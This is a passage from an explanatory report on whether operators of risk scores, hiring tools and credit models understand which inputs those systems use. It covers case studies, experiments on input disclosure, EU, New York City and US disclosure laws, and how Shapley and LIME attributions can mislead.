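The news organisation ProPublica had concluded that Black defendants got higher COMPAS scores than similar white defendants. It assumed that the effect of age on the score followed a straight line. If one group of defendants is younger on average, and the score rises steeply at young ages, a straight line will miss some of the effect of age, and ProPublica may have attributed that effect to race. After subtracting their curve for age, Rudin and colleagues found that the scores did not necessarily depend on race. In their view, ProPublica's false assumption about age had led it to a false conclusion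 about race.

Rudin and colleagues had no data on the 12 vocational and educational items or the 10 on substance abuse, so their own reconstruction also assumes that at nearly every age some people have the lowest possible risk on those subscales. If almost all 19-year-olds get some points for a short work history, for example, even the lowest scores at that age will be too high to show the effect of age alone, and a straight-line relationship between age and score could look curved. They acknowledge that only the company could verify their hypotheses.

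This argument has been so hard to settle because of secrecy, but people also make mistakes about published models. OxRec's developers had published its formulas and weights, yet the probation service used the wrong ones for seven years.

### Why an Apple Card agent could not explain a credit limit

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Apple Card had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. He blamed sex discrimination and said a customer service agent could not explain the algorithm or the difference in limits. The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated Goldman Sachs, the bank that made the card's lending decisions, and described the results in its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021).

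The regulator analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from New York and found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. It also asked the bank to explain its decisions about the people who had complained to the regulator. The bank identified the factors every time, including credit scores, debts, income and missed payments, and none was unlawful. The bank could therefore have answered the entrepreneur's question, but the agent either did not have the information or could not share it. US law requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit, but not when they offer less than the applicant expected.

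The applicants held the clearest false belief in this case. Many thought that spouses who share their finances should get equal terms, but the bank looked at each person's own credit history, and sharing bank accounts did not give both spouses the same one. If only one spouse's name was on the mortgage, for example, only that spouse's record benefited from it. The applicants were partly right, because the application form asked for all sources of income, including a spouse's, so shared income could count.

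The agent's inability to explain the limit shows ignorance at most, and the only evidence for it is the customer's complaint. But the public reaction led the bank, within days, to review the credit files of the entrepreneur's wife and the wife of an Apple co-founder and raise their limits to match their husbands'. For the complaints the regulator examined, the original decisions appeared to follow the bank's credit policy. If that was also true of these two women, the bank overrode outputs that were correct under its own rules.

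The regulator's analysis also does not settle whether the permitted inputs act as proxies for sex. Comparing women and men with the same credit history can't show whether past discrimination caused women's and men's histories to differ. The regulator acknowledges that credit scores can reflect such discrimination even when lenders obey the law.

### Hiring tools that react to file formats and glasses

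Recruiters may unknowingly send inputs to a hiring tool. In *Resume Format, LinkedIn URLs and Other Unexpected Influences on AI Personality Prediction* (2022), Rhea, Markey and colleagues audited Humantic AI and Crystal, two tools that predict an applicant's personality. According to insideBIGDATA's *AI Hiring Experts on President Biden’s AI Bill of Rights* (2022), the same applicant often got different scores depending on whether the tool received a LinkedIn profile, a PDF résumé or a plain-text one.

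The comparison between the PDF and the plain text is more informative than the one with the LinkedIn profile. A LinkedIn profile usually has different content from a résumé, so a different score may be reasonable. A PDF and a plain-text file can contain the same words, and if their scores still differ, then the file format, or the way the tool reads it, is acting as an input, though it presumably has no bearing on the applicant's personality.

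Rhea and colleagues also found that Humantic AI kept linking applicants to other data, often incorrectly. A résumé that contained both an email address and a LinkedIn address could be enough to create such a link. A recruiter who uploads a résumé would naturally assume that the score is based only on that document, and would have no reason to check for other inputs.

Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable* describes a test by journalists at the German public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk of software from Retorio, a Munich company that assesses applicants' personalities from video. Wearing glasses or sitting in front of a bookshelf could change an applicant's assessment. Retorio promises on its website a profile "irrespective of gender, age & ethnicity". That promise doesn't cover glasses or bookshelves, so the test does not contradict it, but a recruiter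 who read it might well conclude that the software ignores everything except the applicant's behaviour.

Both audits provide good evidence about the tools but little about recruiters. What the recruiters believed is a guess based on what the products seem to do, and no particular hiring decision is known to have changed. This makes the audits weaker cases than the Dutch ones, where an official statement can be compared with the software.

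### Inputs that operators create

When an operator's own judgment is one of the inputs, the operator may see it reflected in the output and mistake it for independent confirmation.

Sepsis alerts could cause this mistake. Clinicians who suspect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, order blood cultures and antibiotics. If a prediction model uses those orders, its alert partly repeats the suspicion that led to them, and a clinician who becomes more confident because of the alert is counting that suspicion twice. The second version of the widely used Epic Sepsis Model is built into the electronic medical record, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026). Clinicians' orders usually go into the same record.

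Researchers can test whether a model's predictions echo clinicians' actions by keeping only the predictions made before clinicians acted. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports such a test. When the researchers kept only predictions from before the orders for cultures and intravenous antibiotics, the model became slightly worse at ranking patients under one definition of sepsis and no worse under two others. They also tried keeping only predictions from before the first order for lactic acid, a blood test that clinicians often use when they suspect sepsis. Under one definition, this lowered ranking accuracy to 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but improved a second measure of performance.

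That model's accuracy therefore did not depend much on the treatment orders. The test doesn't rule out the model using less direct signs of clinicians' suspicion, since worried clinicians may also measure a patient's temperature or blood pressure more often before they order anything. The test also didn't measure what clinicians thought the alerts used. Clinicians could plausibly be mistaken about the inputs to sepsis alerts, but no example has been documented.

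Probation officers who use OxRec have to interpret its questions before they can answer them. Its developers counted people as employed if they had at least four hours of paid work a month, but the Dutch probation service also counts volunteering and caring for one's children. If an officer enters "employed" for a volunteer, OxRec applies a weight that the developers estimated from people with paid work. The officer knows what they entered but may be wrong about how it counts. The developers' definitions differ from the probation service's for eleven of the thirteen questions.

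### Why the cases give no rate

Like the interviews with child welfare workers, these cases can't show how common mistakes about inputs are, mainly because investigators pick systems that have already attracted suspicion. The small number of cases is a lesser problem.

Suppose 1,000 organisations use risk scores. Complaints lead to inquiries at ten of them, and investigators find false beliefs about inputs at eight. The rate across all 1,000 could be anywhere from 0.8 percent, if everyone at the other 990 is right about their system, to 99.8 percent, if people at all 990 are wrong. The published reports would be the same either way, so readers could infer almost nothing about the other organisations from the eight mistakes found in ten inquiries.

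Published cases may also miss many errors. An informant prompted the investigation into the Dutch benefit model, and the faults in OxRec went unnoticed until inspectors read the code. Organisations with no informant or inspection may have similar undiscovered faults.

Investigators also look for particular kinds of error. The inquiries into the benefit model, OxRec and Apple Card focused on nationality, ethnicity and sex, because discrimination is unlawful and angers the public. A mistaken belief about how a tool counts volunteer work rarely leads to a complaint. The inspectorate chose to examine the probation service partly because of concerns about discriminatory variables, and came across the swapped formulas during that examination.

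Inquiries that cover a whole set of systems are more informative. The inspectorate listed seven algorithms at the probation service, examined the four that predict reoffending, and found faulty software in one. The data protection authority has reviewed the tax authority's algorithms more broadly. According to Bits of Freedom's *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025), that review found that half of them lacked proper justification, which the tax authority considers exaggerated. Both figures are shares of a known number of systems, but the inspectorate's covers only four tools, chosen because they seemed riskiest, and neither figure measures what staff believed. To estimate how often staff are wrong about inputs, investigators would have to choose systems at random, ask operators which inputs the systems use, and check the answers against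 the running software.

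## Experiments and laws on telling operators which inputs are used

Telling operators which inputs a system uses costs an organisation almost nothing. Several experiments have measured whether this or similar information improves people's decisions. The results range from a clear benefit to some harm, depending on what else people saw and what they could work out for themselves. Some laws also require disclosure, though usually to someone other than the operator.

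### One sentence about Feature A

In Study 2 of *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong gave 521 participants the same kind of forecasting task as in Study 1. Some read one extra sentence saying that the algorithm uses only Feature A. They did not learn the algorithm's formula or how much Feature A counted. Their prediction error was 25 percent lower.

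The researchers estimated how much weight participants gave the algorithm, on the scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (copying it).

| Type of product | Weight without the sentence | Weight with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Private information mattered | about 0.28 | about 0.18 |
| Private information did not matter | about 0.37 | about 0.45 |

Participants who knew what information the algorithm lacked relied on the algorithm less when that information mattered and more when it didn't. The gap between the weights they gave the algorithm in these two cases tripled, from 0.09 to 0.27.

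This reduces error for the operator in the earlier example, whose own estimates run 20 too high. For the product with A = 50 and B = 100, the algorithm's forecast is 75 too low. Lowering the algorithm's weight in the average from 0.28 to 0.18 changes the combined forecast from 6.6 too low to 2.9 too high. For the product with A = 80 and B = 0, the algorithm is exactly right, and raising its weight from 0.37 to 0.45 cuts the error from 12.6 to 11.0.

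In this example, informed participants had learned when to rely on the algorithm more, but they still relied on it far too little. The best weight is 1 when the algorithm is exactly right, and they gave it a weight of about 0.45.

A sentence about the size of the algorithm's training data had no comparable effect, so participants probably didn't improve just because they had read something extra about the algorithm. The sentence about Feature A could still have worked partly as a hint, by drawing attention to the other feature. Even so, the experiment is the most direct evidence so far that knowing a system's inputs changes how people use its output. It doesn't show how many participants would otherwise have held a false belief, since the sentence would also help someone who had no belief about the inputs.

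### Asking only for the adjustment

In Study 3, Balakrishnan and colleagues tried to stop participants from averaging at all by steering them towards using only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm. Prediction error fell by 34 percent, compared with 25 percent in Study 2. Because the two studies were separate experiments, this difference is only weak evidence that the approach works better than disclosure alone.

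Ibrahim, Kim and Tong had proposed a related idea in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*. An organisation can ask a person how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information that the person has and the algorithm doesn't use, instead of asking for the person's own forecast. They prove, in simplified models, that this question leads to more accurate predictions when people's judgments contain random error. Intuitively, people who give only an adjustment have fewer chances to make mistakes, because they don't also have to judge the effects of inputs the algorithm has already handled.

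People can answer this question correctly only if they know which inputs the algorithm uses, so an organisation that asks it would also need to disclose those inputs.

### Reminders about missing house features

In *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023) tested disclosure on a more everyday task. They recruited 664 people through the research platform Prolific and social media, including Facebook groups for home buyers and property investors. Each participant estimated the sale prices of 24 houses with the help of a model.

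Participants saw eight facts about each house, such as its age and zoning, but the model used only five. The researchers withheld from it the rating of the house's materials and finish, the number of full bathrooms, and the type of heating. They also chose the houses so that the missing facts would have raised the model's price for half of the houses and lowered it for the other half. Participants therefore couldn't succeed with a simple rule such as always going above the model's price.

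Participants learned the true price after each estimate for the first 12 houses. They got no feedback for the last 12, which the main results come from. The researchers divided participants into three groups. The first got no notice about the missing facts, and the second got a single notice at the start naming the three missing facts. The third got the same notice and then a reminder beside every house, with the missing facts highlighted in yellow.

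Participants in every group beat the model on average.

| Notice about missing facts | How much closer to the true price than the model, on average |
|---|---|
| None | $17,466 |
| Once, at the start | $15,560 |
| At the start and beside every house | $20,226 |

Neither kind of notice improved accuracy significantly. The group with constant reminders did best, beating the group with no notice by about $2,760, but a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. The experiment does not rule out a modest benefit, however.

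The reminders did change how people combined information. Holstein and colleagues tried to reconstruct each participant's estimates from the model's price and the three missing facts. With constant reminders, the unexplained part of the estimates fell by almost half. This change came entirely from participants who had spent a lot of time browsing homes. Without reminders, many of them seem to have set the model aside and worked from the facts about the house, while those who got reminders were more likely to start from the model's price and adjust it. This result rests on only 172 experienced participants across the three groups.

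Two participants drew opposite conclusions from the same disclosure. One experienced participant, who had seen the single notice, said the model was no help, especially because it was missing information. Another, who had constant reminders, assumed the model was treating each house as average on the facts it lacked, and adjusted the price up or down. This second approach is essentially correct, while the first ignores a useful prediction because it is incomplete. A list of missing inputs may encourage some operators to make the same mistake.

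The single notice made the less experienced participants less accurate, and they gave higher prices overall than similar people who had seen no notice. They may have taken missing information as a reason to raise their prices, when half of the houses called for lowering them. Constant reminders seem to have prevented this harm. The single notice resembles ordinary workplace training, such as the one session that Douglas County's caseworkers attended.

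### Why one disclosure helped and the other didn't

The notices may have told people in the house experiment little that they couldn't work out themselves. Those who saw no notice still saw the true prices of 12 houses next to the model's prices, and could notice that the model priced houses with good finishes too low. Participants in all three groups used the finish rating and the number of bathrooms, and 80 percent mentioned at least one of the missing facts when they described their method. With only eight facts on the screen, people could also check each one. Holstein and colleagues think notices might matter more with longer lists of features.

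The adjustment was also harder. In the demand experiment, participants who learned that the algorithm used only Feature A knew where to look for what it had missed. In the house experiment, participants had to adjust for three missing facts, which were partly reflected in the facts the model used. The type of heating predicts price quite well by itself, but adding it to the model raised accuracy by only 0.80 percentage points, compared with 6.23 for the finish rating. The model had already captured most of heating's predictive value through facts such as the house's age. A person who learns that heating is missing and adjusts for its full effect on price therefore counts most of that effect twice.

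Some people seem to have done this. During the first 12 houses, less experienced participants who had seen a notice made more use of heating than those who had not. The difference disappeared over the last 12, probably because participants had learned from the true prices that heating was not worth much. Many operators don't get such feedback at work. The Allegheny score predicts what will happen over two years, so a screener who adjusts it for the wrong reason can't quickly find out.

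These differences are a more convincing explanation than a fluke in one of the results, but nobody has tested them directly. A good test would repeat the house experiment without the true prices. If people can learn what a model lacks only by being told, the notices should help much more.

### Showing the weights as well

An organisation could go further and show operators how much each input counts. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the model gave everyone the same prediction for nearly every apartment.

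In the main design, the researchers varied only how they presented the model. Some participants saw a model that used two of eight facts, the number of bathrooms and the square footage, while others saw one that used all eight. In each group, half saw the formula with its weights and the other half saw a black box. Before starting, participants had to state correctly how many of the eight facts the model used. Comparing the visible formula with the black box therefore mainly tests the effect of showing weights to people who already have some idea of the inputs.

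The two-input model was simple enough to work out by hand:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Participants who saw this formula were clearly better than the others at guessing what the model would predict, which is how prediction tests measure understanding. But for ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw a black box with eight inputs. Following it more closely would have made their estimates more accurate, because the model's predictions were better than their own.

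The formula also made one kind of mistake harder to catch. The researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula gives

$1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

The model would predict $816,000 for the same apartment with one bathroom. Nobody would pay $700,000 for two more bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment, so the prediction for three bathrooms is far too high. Participants who could see the model's weights should have noticed this more easily, since the weights showed $350,000 for each bathroom. Instead, they stayed closer to the model's inflated price than those who couldn't see them.

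The researchers got the same result in the second experiment, where they cut prices to a tenth to match housing in the rest of the country. In the third, participants estimated every apartment's price before they saw the model, and the weights no longer made a difference.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations. People looking at a formula full of numbers may fail to notice that an apartment is strange, or they may fix on a number they have just seen. In the first two experiments, participants had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own price, and their guess stayed on the screen. Those with the formula correctly guessed that the model would predict a high price. Those with the black box guessed too low, apparently because they assumed that the model would adjust for the odd layout. This false belief about the model may have helped them by leaving a more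 sensible number on the screen when they chose their own price.

The fourth experiment separated these explanations. Participants no longer guessed the model's prediction, yet those who saw the weights still did worse on the strange apartments, so the number on the screen can't be the full explanation. Some participants also saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning improved people's price estimates, and among those who received it, the researchers found no significant difference between people who saw the weights and people who did not. This supports the idea that the weights distracted people from the apartment itself.

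The size of the formula may also matter. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights were the worst at guessing the model's predictions and made the least accurate estimates for ordinary apartments. The researchers noticed this only afterwards, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparisons. But if eight weights hinder people, showing an Allegheny screener 126 weights during a call would probably be worse.

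The strange apartments also illustrate that a list of inputs doesn't show how a model combines them. The eight-input model added separate amounts for bedrooms and bathrooms and never compared the two, but an operator who saw both on the list would reasonably think that it had taken the layout into account. Even an operator who knows every input and every weight can fail to realise that the model ignores how two inputs fit together, unless they think about what a simple sum leaves out.

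The participants were members of the public recruited online and worked on one kind of task, so professionals might handle the formula better. Still, the result makes it risky to assume that more disclosure is always better. The researchers suggest hiding a model's internals until the user asks for them, having people make their own estimate first, and warning them about unusual cases. They directly tested only the warnings.

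### True information that suggests false inputs

A screen can also mislead people about a model's inputs without containing anything false. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that used only race and gender to predict whether law graduates would pass the bar exam. It predicted that Black men would fail and everyone else would pass.

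The data came from about 20,000 people who took the exam in the 1990s. Because most of them passed, the model was right 93.7 percent of the time, but a rule that predicted a pass for everyone would have been right 94.8 percent of the time. The difference of 1.1 percentage points means the model wrongly failed roughly 220 more Black men than it rightly failed.

Each participant reviewed eight candidates and judged whether each would pass. The final sample was 83 people in three groups:

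- The first group of 28 saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note about who had developed the model.
- The second group of 27 also saw statistics about the model's accuracy.
- The third group of 28 saw all of this, plus charts comparing the candidate with others and short profiles of similar candidates.

Everything on the screen was correct, but it gave participants many reasons to think the model used grades, test scores and law school rank. The screen showed similar candidates with their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which hid that the model predicted every Black man would fail.

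Participants who saw everything agreed with the model on 82.6 percent of candidates, compared with 69.5 percent in the other groups. They also reported more trust in the model than the group that saw the least. On a seven-point scale, the group that saw the least rated the model's fairness towards different races at 3.9 on average, and the other two groups rated it at 4.8. Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and overall ethics did not differ significantly between the groups.

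No participant worked out which inputs the model used. When participants explained their views in their own words, only three of the 83 came close, and their answers mixed right and wrong inputs, such as race and family income. Of the 28 who saw the least, 12 mentioned a problem with race or gender, and those who saw more did so less often. Some participants said the model had no racial or gender bias.

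The groups were small. The extra material also contained real information about the candidates, such as the results of similar people, so some participants may have agreed with the model because this information supported the same conclusion, not because they trusted the model more. But almost everyone in each of the three groups made the mistake about inputs, so that finding doesn't depend on comparing the groups. The Douglas County caseworkers made the same kind of mistake about court records. People tend to assume that a model uses whatever data appears beside its output.

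Correll and colleagues did not include a group that read a plain statement of the model's two inputs. Such a statement would probably have changed participants' minds about the model's fairness. It is less certain that they would have noticed it among charts and accuracy figures. The highlighting that Holstein and colleagues used is one way to mark the facts on a screen that the model ignores, and organisations could add it to software that already displays the data.

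### What the EU's AI Act requires, and when

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring that operators learn about a system's inputs. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many that assess people for credit, jobs, public benefits or the risk of reoffending. In the text adopted in 2024, three articles contain the relevant duties.

- Article 13 requires the developer to supply instructions that help the organisation using the system to interpret its output. When appropriate, these must include "specifications for the input data".
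- Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that the people who oversee it can understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly and override it. They must also be able to stay alert to their own tendency to rely on it too much.
- Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to follow the instructions and to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

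None of these clearly gives an operator the sentence that helped in the demand experiment. A developer could specify the input data by listing the fields and file formats that the software accepts, without saying which inputs the system uses. The duty to explain limitations could cover missing inputs, and regulators may come to read it that way, but the Act does not explicitly require a list of them.

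The instructions also go to the organisation, so operators learn their contents only if the employer passes them on. Even then, staff may retain little from training, as the three-hour session in Allegheny County shows.

These duties do not apply yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and the change took effect on 27 July, days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the high-risk rules apply from 2 August 2028. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that the delay covers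 Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain Articles 13, 14 and 26.

The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Developers who follow these standards can presume that they comply with the Act. By October 2026 only the standard on quality management had come out, and the European Parliament reports that the rest were still in development. Developers therefore have little official guidance on how much to tell operators about inputs.

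The amendment also weakened Article 4, which since February 2025 had required organisations to take measures to ensure that staff who work with AI have sufficient "AI literacy". Organisations now need only take measures to support its development. The European Union says that stricter obligations did not suit every organisation and were a burden on smaller ones. Neither version requires training on a particular system's inputs, and C7 would not have learned from a general course on how AI works that the Allegheny tool counts allegations.

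Article 26 requires organisations to tell people who are the subject of a decision that a high-risk system is involved. If the decision seriously affects them, Article 86 lets them ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 isn't delayed, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are delayed, so people probably can't use this right until December 2027.

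The public will get the clearest description of inputs, through an EU database. Developers of most Annex III systems must register them there with a short description of the information they use, including their inputs, and of how they work. The 2024 text exempts systems for policing, migration and border control from giving this description. A bank employee could therefore look up a credit model's inputs, but a police officer might find no public entry for the risk tool they use.

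### New York City's hiring-tool law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools that employers use to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. An employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias each year and must publish a summary of the results. The summary compares how often the tool selects or highly rates people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, but it does not list the inputs that produced those results.

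Candidates who live in the city learn more. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must tell them which job qualifications and characteristics it will assess. These may be as broad as "communication skills", which doesn't tell a candidate whether the tool measures them from a résumé, a video or a personality test. The employer must also disclose the type and source of the data it collects for the tool, either on its website or in reply to a written request, and this is closer to a list of inputs. For a tool like Humantic AI, which linked résumés to other data about the applicant, a full answer would reveal sources that the recruiter might not know about.

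The law doesn't require employers to give recruiters any of this. It also leaves out many of the workplaces where recruiters' beliefs matter most. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. An employer is exempt if its recruiters weigh the score equally with several other factors. Those recruiters have to decide for themselves what the score already covers, and they are the most likely to count the same information twice.

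### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B. A lender that turns down an application must notify the applicant, usually within 30 days, and either state the specific principal reasons or explain how to get them. If the lender used a scoring system, the reasons must be factors that the system actually scored. The notice is more reliable than a general statement about what a model considers because it is limited to those factors and concerns one decision.

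The official commentary on the rule describes acceptable ways to choose the reasons. One is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, and to report the factors on which the applicant fell furthest short. Suppose that a simple scoring system gives these results:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average points | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 5 | 40 | 35 |
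| Income | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Length of credit history | 12 | 15 | 3 |
| Time in current job | 25 | 15 | none |

The notice would list missed payments first, then income. It would omit time in the current job, which the system also used, because this factor helped the applicant. The commentary says that a notice with more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and that the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A person who read only such notices would therefore never see a complete list of inputs and would learn little about their weights.

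The ranking of the reasons also depends on which group the applicant is compared with. Regulation B's commentary also allows a lender to compare the applicant with people who only just passed. If those people averaged 22 points for income and 30 for length of credit history, the applicant's shortfalls would be 2 and 18, and credit history would move ahead of income. Both notices would be lawful and would describe the same model and applicant.

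The applicant gets this information after the decision, so that they can correct an error or improve their chances next time. The rule doesn't require the lender to show it to the loan officer beforehand. A loan officer may see the reasons on screen if the lender's software produces them automatically, but an officer deciding whether to override a refusal also needs to know which inputs helped the applicant. Otherwise, the officer might approve the loan because of a long-held job that already factors into the score.

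| Law | What the operator gets | What the applicant or affected person gets | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Training and instructions, by way of the employer | Notice that a system is involved, and an explanation of some decisions on request | For most Annex III systems, a short description of the inputs |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Nothing | The characteristics assessed, and the type and source of the data | A summary of the bias audit |
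| US credit rules | Nothing | The main reasons for a refusal | Nothing |

Operators could in principle read the information that the law requires to be disclosed to others, but Allegheny County's published list of variables did not prevent its screeners from making mistakes about which inputs its tool used.

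## Experiments on whether feature attributions correct the belief

Plain input disclosure tells an operator which inputs a system uses in general. A feature attribution shows how much each input contributed to one particular output. For example, a screener could learn that a father's jail record raised one family's score and made no difference to another's. If the attribution is accurate and the operator reads it correctly, it should correct false beliefs case by case.

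Showing operators feature attributions can fail in three ways. The attribution may be wrong about which inputs the model used, the operator may misread a correct attribution, or the operator may understand it and still make the same decision. Each failure needs its own remedy, since a better attribution method won't help an operator who misreads a correct chart. Researchers can't distinguish these failures if they record only final decisions.

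### Averaging over every order

The best-known attribution method comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. When the method is applied to a model, the inputs are the members and the output is the winnings.

The calculation starts from the model's average output, which is the best guess about a case when none of its inputs are known. It then adds the inputs one at a time and records how much the expected output changes with each. An input's effect can depend on which others are already there, so the calculation goes through every possible order and averages the changes:

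credit for input i = average over all orders of [v(inputs before i, plus i) − v(inputs before i)]

Here v(S) is the output to expect when only the inputs in the set S are known.

Suppose a tool adds 10 points only when a report involves both an infant and a past referral. Starting from a report with neither, adding the infant first changes nothing, and adding the referral then adds 10 points. In the reverse order, the infant adds the 10 points, so averaging over the two orders gives each a credit of 5.

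The credits always add up to the difference between this output and the average output. The number of possible orders for 126 inputs is 212 digits long, so software usually works from a sample of them. When the model is a weighted sum of its inputs, one common version of the method gives each input a credit equal to its weight times the difference between its value and its average. In the demand example, the algorithm's forecast was 131 + 1.6A. For a product with A = 80, where the average is 50, A gets a credit of 1.6 × 30 = 48. The operator who added 48 because they wrongly thought the algorithm had left out A would have seen on the chart that A already had a credit of 48.

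### Credit for an input the model ignores

The definition doesn't settle what to assume about the inputs that have not yet been added. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show why this matters with a model that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and outputs x₁. In the data, the two inputs are always equal, and they are 0 half the time and 1 the other half. The average output is 0.5, so when both inputs are 1 and the output is 1, there is a difference of 0.5 to divide between them.

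One version of the method keeps the correlation, so if x₂ is known to be 1, x₁ must be 1 too, and the expected output rises to 1. The other version sets x₂ to 1 but still draws x₁ from its usual range, as though the two were unrelated, so the expected output stays at 0.5.

| Order | Respects correlation: x₁ | Respects correlation: x₂ | Breaks correlation: x₁ | Breaks correlation: x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
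| x₁ first, then x₂ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| x₂ first, then x₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average (the credit) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |

The version that accounts for correlation gives half the credit to an input that the model ignores. Suppose x₁ were a family's child welfare record and x₂, the ignored input, were the parents' court record. A Douglas County caseworker who wrongly believed that the tool used court records would then see a chart that seemed to confirm that belief.

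An unused input can get credit even when its correlation with a used input is imperfect. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) varies the example so that x₂ matches x₁ only some of the time. If they match 90% of the time and both are 1, the unused x₂ still gets 0.2 of the 0.5.

The same thing happens with real data. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, used health survey records of 25,535 people to predict death within five years. Their model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. The version of the attribution method that breaks correlations between inputs gave body mass index no credit. The version that preserves them gave body mass index some credit, and gave less to the four inputs the model used.

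*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes some researchers' argument that an input with no direct effect may still deserve credit, because crediting it can expose a model's use of a proxy. Chen and colleagues conclude that the right version depends on the question. They recommend breaking the correlations between inputs to explain a particular model, and preserving them to learn about the world, such as which genes affect a cancer's response to a drug.

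An operator who wants to know whether the system uses an input therefore needs the version that breaks correlation. But that version can mislead an operator who is deciding whether to adjust for a fact. In the demand example where A acted as a proxy for B, the chart would correctly show zero for B, but an operator who therefore added B's full effect would double count whatever part of it A already reflected.

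Breaking correlation also has a technical drawback, because the method has to run the model on cases that never occur, such as x₁ = 0 with x₂ = 1. A complicated model may behave strangely on such cases. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), critics of this version say it can give implausibly large credits to highly correlated inputs.

Operators may not know which version of Shapley attribution they are looking at. Janzing and colleagues point out that in the theory behind SHAP, a popular software package for Shapley attribution, correlations between inputs were preserved, while the software broke them as an approximation. They think the approximation was right and the theory wrong, and they wrote their paper partly to stop others from "improving" the software to match the theory.

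### How heatmaps work

An image classifier's inputs are pixels, and their attributions are usually shown as a heatmap over the image. A simple method colours each pixel by how much the output would change if that pixel changed slightly. SmoothGrad refines this by averaging the results over many copies of the image, each with random noise added. Another refinement, integrated gradients, gradually changes a blank image into the real one and adds up each pixel's effect on the output along the way.

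A heatmap shows where the important pixels are, but not what about them mattered. A bright patch over a collarbone could reflect a fracture, the density of the bone or a label lying across it, and the operator has to supply the interpretation.

### The wolf and the husky

An early experiment made attributions look very promising. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, a method that repeatedly alters an input, measures how the prediction changes, and fits a simple model to the results. To test whether LIME helped people spot a bad classifier, they deliberately trained one to distinguish wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier learned to predict "wolf" for any animal in front of snow or a light background.

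The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They looked at ten of the classifier's predictions, including two mistakes, one on a husky in snow and the other on a wolf without snow. They said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again.

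| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |

In this experiment the attribution was right, most of the students understood it, and several changed their minds about the classifier. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for part of the gain, but probably not for all 13 extra students out of 27.

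The conditions were unusually favourable, though. Snow is easy to see and obviously irrelevant to whether an animal is a wolf, and these students had learned in class that classifiers pick up such cues. Nearly half had thought of snow without help.

Ribeiro and colleagues also found benefits for people without this training. They showed online workers the words that a classifier used to tell Christian from atheist writing, and asked them to mark the ones it should ignore. The classifier performed better on new web pages after it was retrained without the marked words. This task was also favourable, since the workers were looking for faults and only had to judge whether each word was related to religion.

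### Cues that nobody suspected

Operators usually don't know there is a fault to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested explanations under this condition in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They trained image classifiers to rely on one of three irrelevant cues: a hospital's text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. For example, they pasted the tag onto every hand X-ray from a child who had not reached puberty.

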